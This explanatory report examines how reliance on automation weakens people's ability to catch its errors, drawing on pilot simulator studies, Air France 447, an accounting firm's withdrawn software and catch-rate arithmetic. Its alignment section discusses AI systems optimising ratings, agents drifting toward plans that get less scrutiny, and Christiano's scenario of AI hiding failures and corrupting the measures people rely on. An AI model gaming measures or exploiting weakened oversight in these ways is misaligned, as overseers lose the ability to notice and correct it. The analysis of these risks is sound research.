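# How reliance on AI can weaken people's ability to notice its errors

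## Why this loss would be hard to notice

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces and correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it requires organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

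Oversight capacity is the ability of the people responsible for a system to notice and correct its errors. It depends on skill (knowing what a right answer looks like), attention (actually looking) and independent sources (information that comes from neither the system nor material it produced). Since at least the early 1980s, automation researchers have worried that working with a reliable machine weakens all three. The loss may also be hard to notice, because people lose the abilities they would need to see the system's mistakes.

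### How good results cover the loss

A publishing house might buy an AI system to translate its French contracts and have the editor who used to translate them check the drafts instead. In the first months she checks well. She translated a contract herself only last week, so she notices odd clauses. She doesn't trust the system yet, so she reads every line, and when in doubt she calls a lawyer in Lyon. Two years later, she hasn't translated a page unaided for well over a year, and she skims the drafts because they have nearly always been right. The lawyer now uses the same system. When a draft turns a deadline for giving notice into a deadline for payment, she misses the error and approves it.

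She has no reason to think that anything has changed. The contracts go out faster than before and nobody has complained. Her assisted performance, which is how well she and the system do the task together, is high. Her unaided performance, which is how well she does it alone, has fallen, but nobody ever switches the system off. Gan and Gan make the general point that a person may do better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and that a single measurement taken with the tool on cannot show whether this is happening.

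*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) builds this idea into a small model. Each task a person does alone closes part of the gap between their current skill and full mastery. Doing the same task with AI closes much less of it, and repeated reliance can also slowly reduce their skill. The paper's hypothesis is that performance stays acceptable while the work is familiar, and that the weakness shows only when conditions change. A model like this can show that the hypothesis is internally consistent, but not that it is true of real people.

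Some testimony suggests that this loss is hard to notice. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports what hospital staff said about working with an AI planning tool called RadPlan. They described a decline in their manual planning and quality checking, and one physicist admitted to sometimes doubting their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI. An administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" When a colleague raised the loss of skill, the same administrator answered that the department was 15% faster. The staff then discussed near-misses that they had never connected with fading skill. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how much skill was lost, but the near-misses suggest that the staff had seen signs of the loss without recognising them.

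### Deskilling, never-skilling, complacency and bias

Several different things can go wrong with a human checker, and they call for different remedies.

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. A driver who knew every back street of her city follows a navigation app for five years, and when her phone dies she cannot find the hospital. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The driver's son learned to drive with the app running and never learned the city's layout. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". Junior doctors become experts by working through progressively harder cases under supervision, and if an AI system keeps supplying the answer, they may miss the cases that would have taught them most.

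Automation complacency and automation bias can affect people whose skills are intact. Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less closely than its errors warrant. For example, a shopper who has never found a mistake on a receipt might stop reading receipts. Automation bias means following a machine's advice against other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer might send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because her spell-checker underlined nothing. Gan and Gan summarise earlier research which found that automation bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

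A complacent reviewer can improve immediately by checking more carefully, but a deskilled one has to practise again, and someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning. Sources disagree about how easy deskilling is to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that it is the most visible of the skill failures, because people do worse on assessments they once did well on, and in principle the most straightforward to fix, by restoring practice. If so, the worry about hidden loss seems exaggerated. Natali and colleagues say deskilling is gradual, often imperceptible and hard to measure, though they add that conclusive evidence remains limited and that a well-designed AI tutor can build skill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), on AI-assisted programming, repeats a warning that people may be unable to detect the decline in themselves.

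These views conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who kept the old test results can detect deskilling by repeating the test without the AI. The person doing the work, or a manager who sees only finished output, is much less likely to notice it. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the driver's son has no earlier result to compare with. Someone would have to compare him with people who learned without the app, and the longer the app has been around, the fewer of them there are.

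### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It discusses operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

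Taking over manual control requires skills that deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also takes over just when something is wrong with the plant, so the job calls for more skill than usual. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

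Watching for errors is also hard. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

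Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the fault has grown beyond control. For this reason she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also observed that the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had learned the work by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills. The first people to oversee a new system are therefore probably the best overseers it will ever have, and a trial that relies on them will make human oversight look more dependable than it later turns out to be.

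Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or else having them practise on simulators, but warned that a fault no one has thought of cannot be simulated. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) similarly concluded that the more people depend on technology, the more they need well-practised staff as the last line of defence.

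Even a sensible organisation may choose not to pay for unaided practice, as Gan and Gan show in a simulation. Their simulated organisation pays the full cost of every error that slips through, foresees that unused skill will fade, and decides how much practice to keep. With a mediocre automatic checker, it keeps all of it. Staff and checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and staff still detect 75.0% on the day the checker breaks down. With an excellent checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice. Detection rises to 99.3% while the checker works, but is 21.5% on the day it breaks down. Skill still reduces errors when the checker is good, but each extra bit of skill reduces them by less, so the last hours of practice are no longer worth their cost.

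These percentages follow from the numbers that Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. In the simulation, the checker's failure is obvious, so retraining starts at once, and the gap in detection between the two organisations shrinks from more than 50 points to 6 within ten periods. If nobody noticed the failure, retraining would not start. However, Gan and Gan allow that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second good check or can safely postpone the decision.

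### What a log of caught errors leaves out

Many organisations judge an automated system by the mistakes their reviewers find in its output, which can be badly misleading. In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers notice 80% of the wrong outputs (their catch rate) and miss the rest (escaped errors). A year later, the system makes fewer errors, but the reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Both changes reduce the number of errors found, so the organisation could mistake the reviewers' decline for further improvement in the system.

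| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 60 |
| Escaped errors | 40 | 90 |

The system's errors have fallen by a quarter, but escaped errors, the ones that reach customers or patients, have more than doubled. A manager who reads the log sees caught errors drop from 160 to 60 and concludes that the system has become much better. If the manager assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors, they will estimate 75 errors in total and 15 escapes, which is one-sixth of the true number of escapes.

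The log records only the product of the error rate and the catch rate. Sixty caught errors could come from the real situation in the table, from a system that is wrong 0.75% of the time with reviewers who catch 80% of its errors, or from a system that is wrong 6% of the time with reviewers who catch 10%, in which case 540 errors escape. The log alone can't distinguish these cases, so the manager needs to measure the catch rate another way, for instance by planting known errors among the outputs.

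Most customers wouldn't notice the difference either. If reviewers fix every error they catch, the share of correct outputs after review falls from 99.6% to 99.1%. To keep the number of missed errors at the original 40, the system would have had to cut its error rate to about 0.67%, a third of what it was, because the share of errors that reviewers miss has tripled.

The same ambiguity arises when people review AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and ask a person for approval along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that a reviewer may disagree with an agent less often over time because the reviewer has become more acquiescent, rather than because the agent has improved. They suggest also looking at how long each review takes. If review times drop while approval rates hold steady, the reviewer is probably paying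 less attention.

### AI whose goals are slightly wrong

The errors in the table could be of any kind, such as a slip in arithmetic or a misread date. Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, worry about errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a company trains a system on customer ratings, and the system comes to aim for answers that please customers. Those answers are mostly the correct ones, so the fault is slight. A natural plan is to release the system, watch how it behaves and correct problems as they appear, which assumes that someone will notice them.

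Correcting the system's errors can make this loss harder to notice. Suppose the developer retrains the system on the 60 errors logged in the second year, and mistakes of those kinds never recur. The next year's log will be empty even though the 90 errors that the reviewers missed are still there, because these reviewers do not see errors of that sort.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop of this kind. A tired overseer approves an agent's plans quickly and accepts its explanations as long as they are fluent. If the developer treats those approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the agent shifts towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which get even less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper summarises the wider problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Its case draws on extensive earlier research on automation and AI use,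 but it presents the training loop as a possibility and does not measure it in a deployed system.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is unfolding. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people will fail to learn it. Their answer to the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary is stronger. If developers align systems by training them on human preferences, the result depends on the raters' judgement, and the quality of that judgement is what is in doubt.

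In an influential 2019 account, *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how such failures might play out across a whole society. He argues that machine learning is good at pursuing easily measured goals, and that as this pursuit grows more powerful, its results diverge from what people care about. A police force that has to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security can eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people cope by recognising such problems and choosing better measures, but eventually this becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals. Christiano adds that a society good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized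 one to warn it.

This argument does not depend on people losing skills, because human judgement could stay as good as it is today and still fall behind. Deskilling would make matters worse by weakening people during the period in which Christiano thinks they can still put things right. He is less gloomy than the post sounds, and wrote in the comments that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the slow decline would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything. Even in the first case, someone would have to notice the damage before undoing it.

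*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people, for example as workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. The paper argues that people would not necessarily notice and stop this. Its main reason concerns their ability to act more than their ability to notice, since companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their money on shaping the policies and opinions that might have restrained them. But it also gives reasons why the shift could be hard to notice. Growth and apparent prosperity may mask it. If officials need more AI to review what AI has decided, the review is no longer independent. And many economic, cultural and political systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

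Kulveit and colleagues add to Bainbridge's account that firms and individuals may stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, so never-skilling can begin before the AI is any good at the task. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because an interruption is one of the few events that would force people to work unaided and find out what they can still do.

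### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who raise this worry do not always separate its strong and weak versions. In the strong version, the harm removes every sign of itself. The people who depend on the system never find out, because everything that could have alerted them is gone or now passes through the system. In the weak version, the harm removes some signs and delays others, so people find out late, and perhaps in a way nobody planned.

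The editor's mistranslated contract fits the weak claim. She missed the error, but the French firm will eventually write to ask for its money. Surfacing time is the time between an error escaping notice and its effects revealing it, and here it might be a few months. If the weak claim is true, much depends on whether errors surface faster than people lose the ability to recognise and repair them. For this error to fit the strong claim, the French firm would have to use the same system, act on the same mistake and not check its own bank account. Even Christiano, whose scenario comes closest to the strong claim, expected that most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt the sensors people rely on would pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this protection to fail only late.

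The two claims are hard to test against history, because every loss on record is one that somebody noticed. One documented discovery refutes the strong claim for the trade in which it happened, but no number of discoveries could show that other trades are not losing skills unnoticed. How a loss was discovered is more informative. A loss that people spot in ordinary work is less worrying than one that came to light because a contract lapsed, or because an outside researcher happened to have measurements from before the system arrived. If it always took an accident or an outsider to discover losses in a trade, the weak claim would be the true one, and the people doing the work would still have had no warning of their own.

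## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Aviation has unusually direct evidence about unaided performance because researchers can put working airline pilots in a realistic simulator, switch off the automation and record what happens. This evidence shows a loss of skill, though the most important loss is probably not the one people fear, that pilots have forgotten how to fly.

### What the automation does and what the crew does

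On a modern airliner, a flight director calculates the control movements needed to keep the aircraft on a chosen course, height or speed, and displays them as bars on the pilot's main screen. A pilot who follows the bars is flying by hand but does not have to work out which movements to make. The autopilot moves the controls itself, and the autothrottle sets engine power.

The flight management computer takes over most of the navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter a list of waypoints (points along the route) with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distance, time and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and steers to each waypoint in turn. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments, warns the crew when one fails, and often recommends what to do.

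The crew still has to program all this, supervise it and take over when it stops working. Pilots are meant to supervise actively. When the computer picks the point to start descending, for example, they should check it with a rough calculation of their own. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, point out that pilots who supervise this way are still practising the mental part of the job, unlike those who program the route and then think about something else.

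### Sixteen pilots with the automation off

Casner and colleagues started from an experiment published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills (reading the instruments and moving the controls) had held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal, had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots keep flying, but automation might have a similar effect if they stop doing these mental tasks themselves.

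Casner and colleagues recruited sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a session of about five hours, each flew a 747 simulator into an airport that most of them had never used. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out tasks on request, but had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

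The researchers first tested hand-eye skills. The pilots followed a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand missed about 10% of their altitude assignments, against 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They struggled most during the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown versions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but mostly intact, even though only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off.

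The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but they then had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude that they had read off the chart and said aloud. Four did not set the course for the final approach, and flew two nautical miles or more to one side of the point where they should have decided whether to land. Three went below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one of the sixteen made none of these errors.

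In the last test, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the alerting system and caused three instrument failures. Two affected only the pilot's own altimeter (which shows height) or heading indicator, and correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, a simulated blockage made every airspeed display wrong.

| Of 16 pilots | False altitude | False heading | False airspeed |
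|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Flew off course or height, or reached the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Worked out the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned height. When the airspeed reading was false, fifteen of the sixteen pilots flew until the control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was close to a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, and the others had between four and thirteen.

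The researchers also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that automation gives pilots spare time, and that those who use it to follow the flight keep their mental skills while the others lose them.

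That is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. With sixteen people, a correlation is imprecise, and pilots who daydream may have been weaker navigators from the start. All sixteen said that their early training in beacon navigation had been thorough, and none had practised it recently, so deskilling is the natural explanation, but Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores to confirm it. The silent co-pilot also made the test harsher than a real flight, in which the other pilot would be expected to speak up.

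### Precision at the controls

A larger German study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), found a greater decline in manual flying skills. It tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department chose them at random, which avoids a weakness of studies that rely on volunteers, since pilots who doubt their own skills may be less likely to volunteer. The pilots were captains and first officers, some from short-haul Airbus A320s and some from long-haul A340s.

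Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a simulator, with gusty wind and cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed. The pilot then had to follow two radio beams to the runway, one for left-right position and one for height, by keeping needles centred on a display. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the beams.

Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school. In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) analysed the same flights in more detail. The short-haul pilots had landed an aircraft themselves about 16 times in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots only two to four times. Yet the long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours,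 more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers. In the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet, the long-haul pilots' typical deviation was about twice as large, whether they corrected constantly or held a smooth path slightly to one side.

Some of these deviations were serious. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper covering 57 pilots, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) checked each approach against the limits pilots must meet to keep their licences. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside these limits, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. All 57 held valid licences and had four simulator sessions a year.

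The main weakness of the German work is that long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft. The long-haul A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and responds less nimbly. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and both must land within the same limits, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effects of lack of practice from those of aircraft type. The captains in the 57-pilot comparison had also spent their latest simulator sessions mostly on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand.

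The American and German results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so a pilot who wandered within the limits scored the same as one who flew perfectly. The German researchers measured every deviation, so they could see a decline in precision well before it became an operational error. Their pilots also varied enough in how much they practised for the researchers to detect an effect. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between reported practice and accuracy on the arrival and approach, but few of their pilots practised much. The German evidence is better on hand control, but the researchers did not test navigation or the recognition of failed instruments, where Casner's pilots made their most dangerous mistakes.

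Pilots may not know that their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing everyone. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

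The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The plane was cruising at about 35,000 feet in light turbulence. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

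The less experienced co-pilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected with large sideways movements while also pulling the nose up. Within ten seconds he had raised it to 11 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, read out the warning messages in a disorganised way, and asked him several times to descend. The co-pilot at the controls partly complied. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. He applied full power and kept pulling back, and the aircraft reached 38,000 feet and stalled.

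About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three airspeed displays agreed again, but by then the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. Neither he nor the co-pilots ever identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

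Haslbeck and colleagues list this accident among those that exposed inadequate manual skills caused by a lack of recent practice and training. The investigators' account supports the lack of training more clearly than the lack of practice. The co-pilots had practiced stalls only in basic training and in one or two A320 simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. They had little chance to learn how the aircraft behaves at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall warning is very small. The investigators wrote that training did not make up for "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude", and that it limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. The problem was therefore partly that pilots had never acquired the skills (never-skilling), rather than that they had lost them (deskilling).

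The records also show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season. In that exercise, the fault could appear as a simple disagreement between readings, and the trainees knew roughly what to expect. Over the Atlantic, the fault set off a burst of unexplained warnings, which the crew never connected with the procedure they had practised.

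More landings by hand probably would not have saved the crew. The co-pilot at the controls had made one landing in the previous month, much like the long-haul pilots in the German study, but he did not need the skill of following needles to a runway. Even in the changed control mode, the aircraft would have almost held level flight by itself, and needed only moderate corrections to keep its wings level. The pilots needed to understand that they could leave the nose alone, and then that climbing at that height was using up their speed. This is closer to the mental skills that weakened in Casner's pilots. Fifteen of those sixteen pilots also followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning, although fourteen of them lowered the nose at the first warning.

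Several causes had little to do with anyone's skill. The pilot may have been following the flight director's bars, which disappeared and came back, and at times indicated a nose-up position. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Crews in earlier airspeed failures had often doubted whether the stall warning was relevant. The captain had left the cockpit without formally naming a deputy, and the two co-pilots told each other little about what they were trying to do.

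The accident is weak evidence that automation had worn away the pilots' skills, since nobody had measured those skills beforehand. It is stronger evidence that automation had kept them from ever flying by hand in the conditions where they suddenly had to. This fits Bainbridge's point that automation returns control to people at the worst moment.

### More flying by hand

The obvious remedy is more practice. Casner and colleagues recommend at least some extra flying on raw instrument data, because following a flight director's bars by hand probably does not keep instrument-reading skills sharp. For navigation and diagnosis, they suggest more frequent practice in flight, in simulators or on ordinary computers. They also consider training pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest giving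 long-haul crews extra hand-flying training, or moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul aircraft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved in the same direction. In February 2022, *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the agency had drafted guidelines suggesting more opportunities for manual flying, citing persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. The final version, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), came out that November. It covers manual flying, the management of automated systems, monitoring by the pilot who is not flying, and the control of an aircraft's speed and height together. The Air France crew lacked an understanding of the last of these. As an advisory circular, the document only recommends practices to airlines and training centres, so its effect depends on what each airline does with it.

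The evidence that more practice works is indirect. The German results suggest that pilots who land more often fly more precisely, but the researchers compared different pilots in different aircraft. A better test would give some long-haul pilots extra hand-flying, leave similar colleagues on the normal schedule, and compare the two groups a few months later. Neither Casner's group nor the German one did this. The evidence is less encouraging for diagnosing failures. Seven of Casner's sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers a few familiar faults and doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. The Air France crew's simulator exercise fits that explanation.

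Haslbeck and colleagues also warn about the opposite policy, in which an airline decides that hand-flying is a risk and tells its crews to keep the automation on. That could well prevent some errors today, but the crews would depend more and more on the automation never failing.

### How the loss came to light

The decline did not show up clearly in ordinary flying. For a master's thesis, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes examined incident reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to NASA about badly controlled approaches flown by hand. Puentes found no significant difference between aircraft with traditional cockpits and those with advanced ones. This might mean that the loss of skill is too small to matter on most flights. But voluntary reports contain only what pilots noticed and chose to report, so, like a log of caught errors, they leave out the errors that pilots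 missed.

Researchers measured the loss of flying skill in simulators years before accidents made it a public concern. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues date the first cockpits with electronic displays to the late 1970s, and a published warning about fading flying skills to 1986. In 1995, Veillette reported a simulator study in which pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to older cockpits. In 2011, two years after the Air France crash, Lowy's Associated Press article *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* reported that safety and industry officials feared more deadly accidents from the loss of hands-on skill. The FAA's circular followed in 2022, 27 years after Veillette's study.

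A pilot's error shows quickly. In Casner's simulator, a pilot who trusted a false airspeed soon felt the control column shake. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds, but none of the crew recognised the stall. The prompt warning did not help them because they could not interpret it.

Searchers found the wreckage only in April 2011, 3,900 metres down, and raised the flight data and cockpit voice recorders that May. Both recorders could still be read after almost two years on the seabed, so the investigators could explain the crew's actions in detail. They published their final report in July 2012, three years after the crash.

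## Accountants whose software was withdrawn

Researchers can test pilots in a simulator with the autopilot switched off, but similar tests of office staff are rare. An accounting firm in Finland unintentionally ran one in 2015, when its managers withdrew a program that had handled a complicated job for years. The accountants found that they could no longer do the job properly without it.

The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). They returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), with more interviews and a theory of how the accountants had lost their skills. They call the firm AccComp and the program FAMSyst to keep the companies anonymous.

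### What the program did

AccComp kept the books for other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of expensive equipment. When such a company buys a turbine, it spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish rules allow it to write off one amount in its own accounts and a different amount for tax. For example, it might write off €100,000 in its accounts in the first year but only €60,000 in its tax return. The other €40,000 stays "on the shelf", and somebody has to report it on an extra form and keep track of it. These differences build up over the years, and if nobody adjusts for them, the two sets of figures stop matching and the cause is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

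An accountant using FAMSyst typed in an asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program worked out both sets of figures, tracked the differences and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

AccComp used the program from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 paper. The researchers wrote in the 2018 paper that the firm had used it for over a decade, and Lenharo repeats that figure in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The 2023 paper's dates are probably more reliable, because they come from a more detailed reconstruction that included further interviews with the team leader who had introduced the program.

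### What the accountants could no longer do

Senior managers withdrew FAMSyst because they wanted one standard accounting system for the whole company, not because it had failed. Its replacement had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing much of the work in Excel. They had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything FAMSyst did. One accountant recalled that the planners left out the function that allocated depreciation differences to the assets, which they considered a "luxury feature".

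Nobody made these allocations by hand either. Some months after the change, the tax agency and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. One accountant said it took a year to notice the missing allocations, and the gap eventually covered two years. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all. The staff could not repair the accounts, so AccComp hired consultants from the company that made FAMSyst, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

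The accountants also no longer knew how to calculate and report some kinds of depreciation, or how to find the right figures for the tax forms. The head of the unit, who knew this work well, asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant replied that they came from the FAMSyst report.

Some of this was deskilling and some was never-skilling. Sue (all names are pseudonyms) had long experience with fixed assets and had lost some of what she knew. Her colleague Amy had not done the work before FAMSyst arrived, so she had never learned to do it by hand. Amy said they hadn't even known the allocations should be done. The program had kept her from knowing the task existed, which is a different problem from forgetting how to do it.

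To rebuild their skills, the accountants opened old client records that were still available in FAMSyst and worked backwards from its results to its method. They studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for later use. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The team leader, John, called the change excruciating but thought it might be a good return to the roots.

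### How the vicious circle works

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A quick remedy relieves a symptom but weakens the slower remedy that would treat the cause. For instance, a tired person who drinks more coffee may put off fixing their sleep.

The circle begins when accountants hand a tedious job to the program, which immediately gives them less to do. Since the program keeps getting the job right, they stop worrying about it and then put less effort into following, understanding and checking the work. They forget some of what they knew and do not learn new rules. The job becomes harder to do alone, which gives them another reason to leave it to the program.

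FAMSyst's makers had tried to prevent this. The program could show the reasoning behind its calculations, and the company offered training. The accountants made little use of either.

| Part of the job | What FAMSyst took over | How it could keep people informed | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the steps | Calculated and allocated depreciation | A help key explained each step | Rarely pressed it |
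| Knowing the tax rules | Updated itself when the law changed | Notices, a manual and training | Paid little attention, since the program already knew |
| Checking the result | Filled in forms and drafted answers | Statements to help verify the reports | Sent reports without further checks and copied the answers |

The explanations may even have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations reassured the accountants that they could always look up the reasoning if they needed it. That makes it easier to rely on a program without ever looking anything up.

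A second vicious circle involves the firm's managers. As the accountants rely on the program, they have time for other work and the firm becomes more productive. Managers see the gain and no damage, so they have little reason to spend money on preserving skills. Without pressure from managers, the staff put still less effort into understanding the job. AccComp had appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, but it only encouraged the others to attend and never tested their knowledge. The appointed expert was unhappy about the software's withdrawal and left soon afterwards, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

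The researchers also describe the opposite cycle, in which people who do a difficult job attentively get better at it, find it less of a burden and have less need to hand it over. Building skill this way is slower than using the program, so a manager comparing the two over a single quarter will usually prefer the program.

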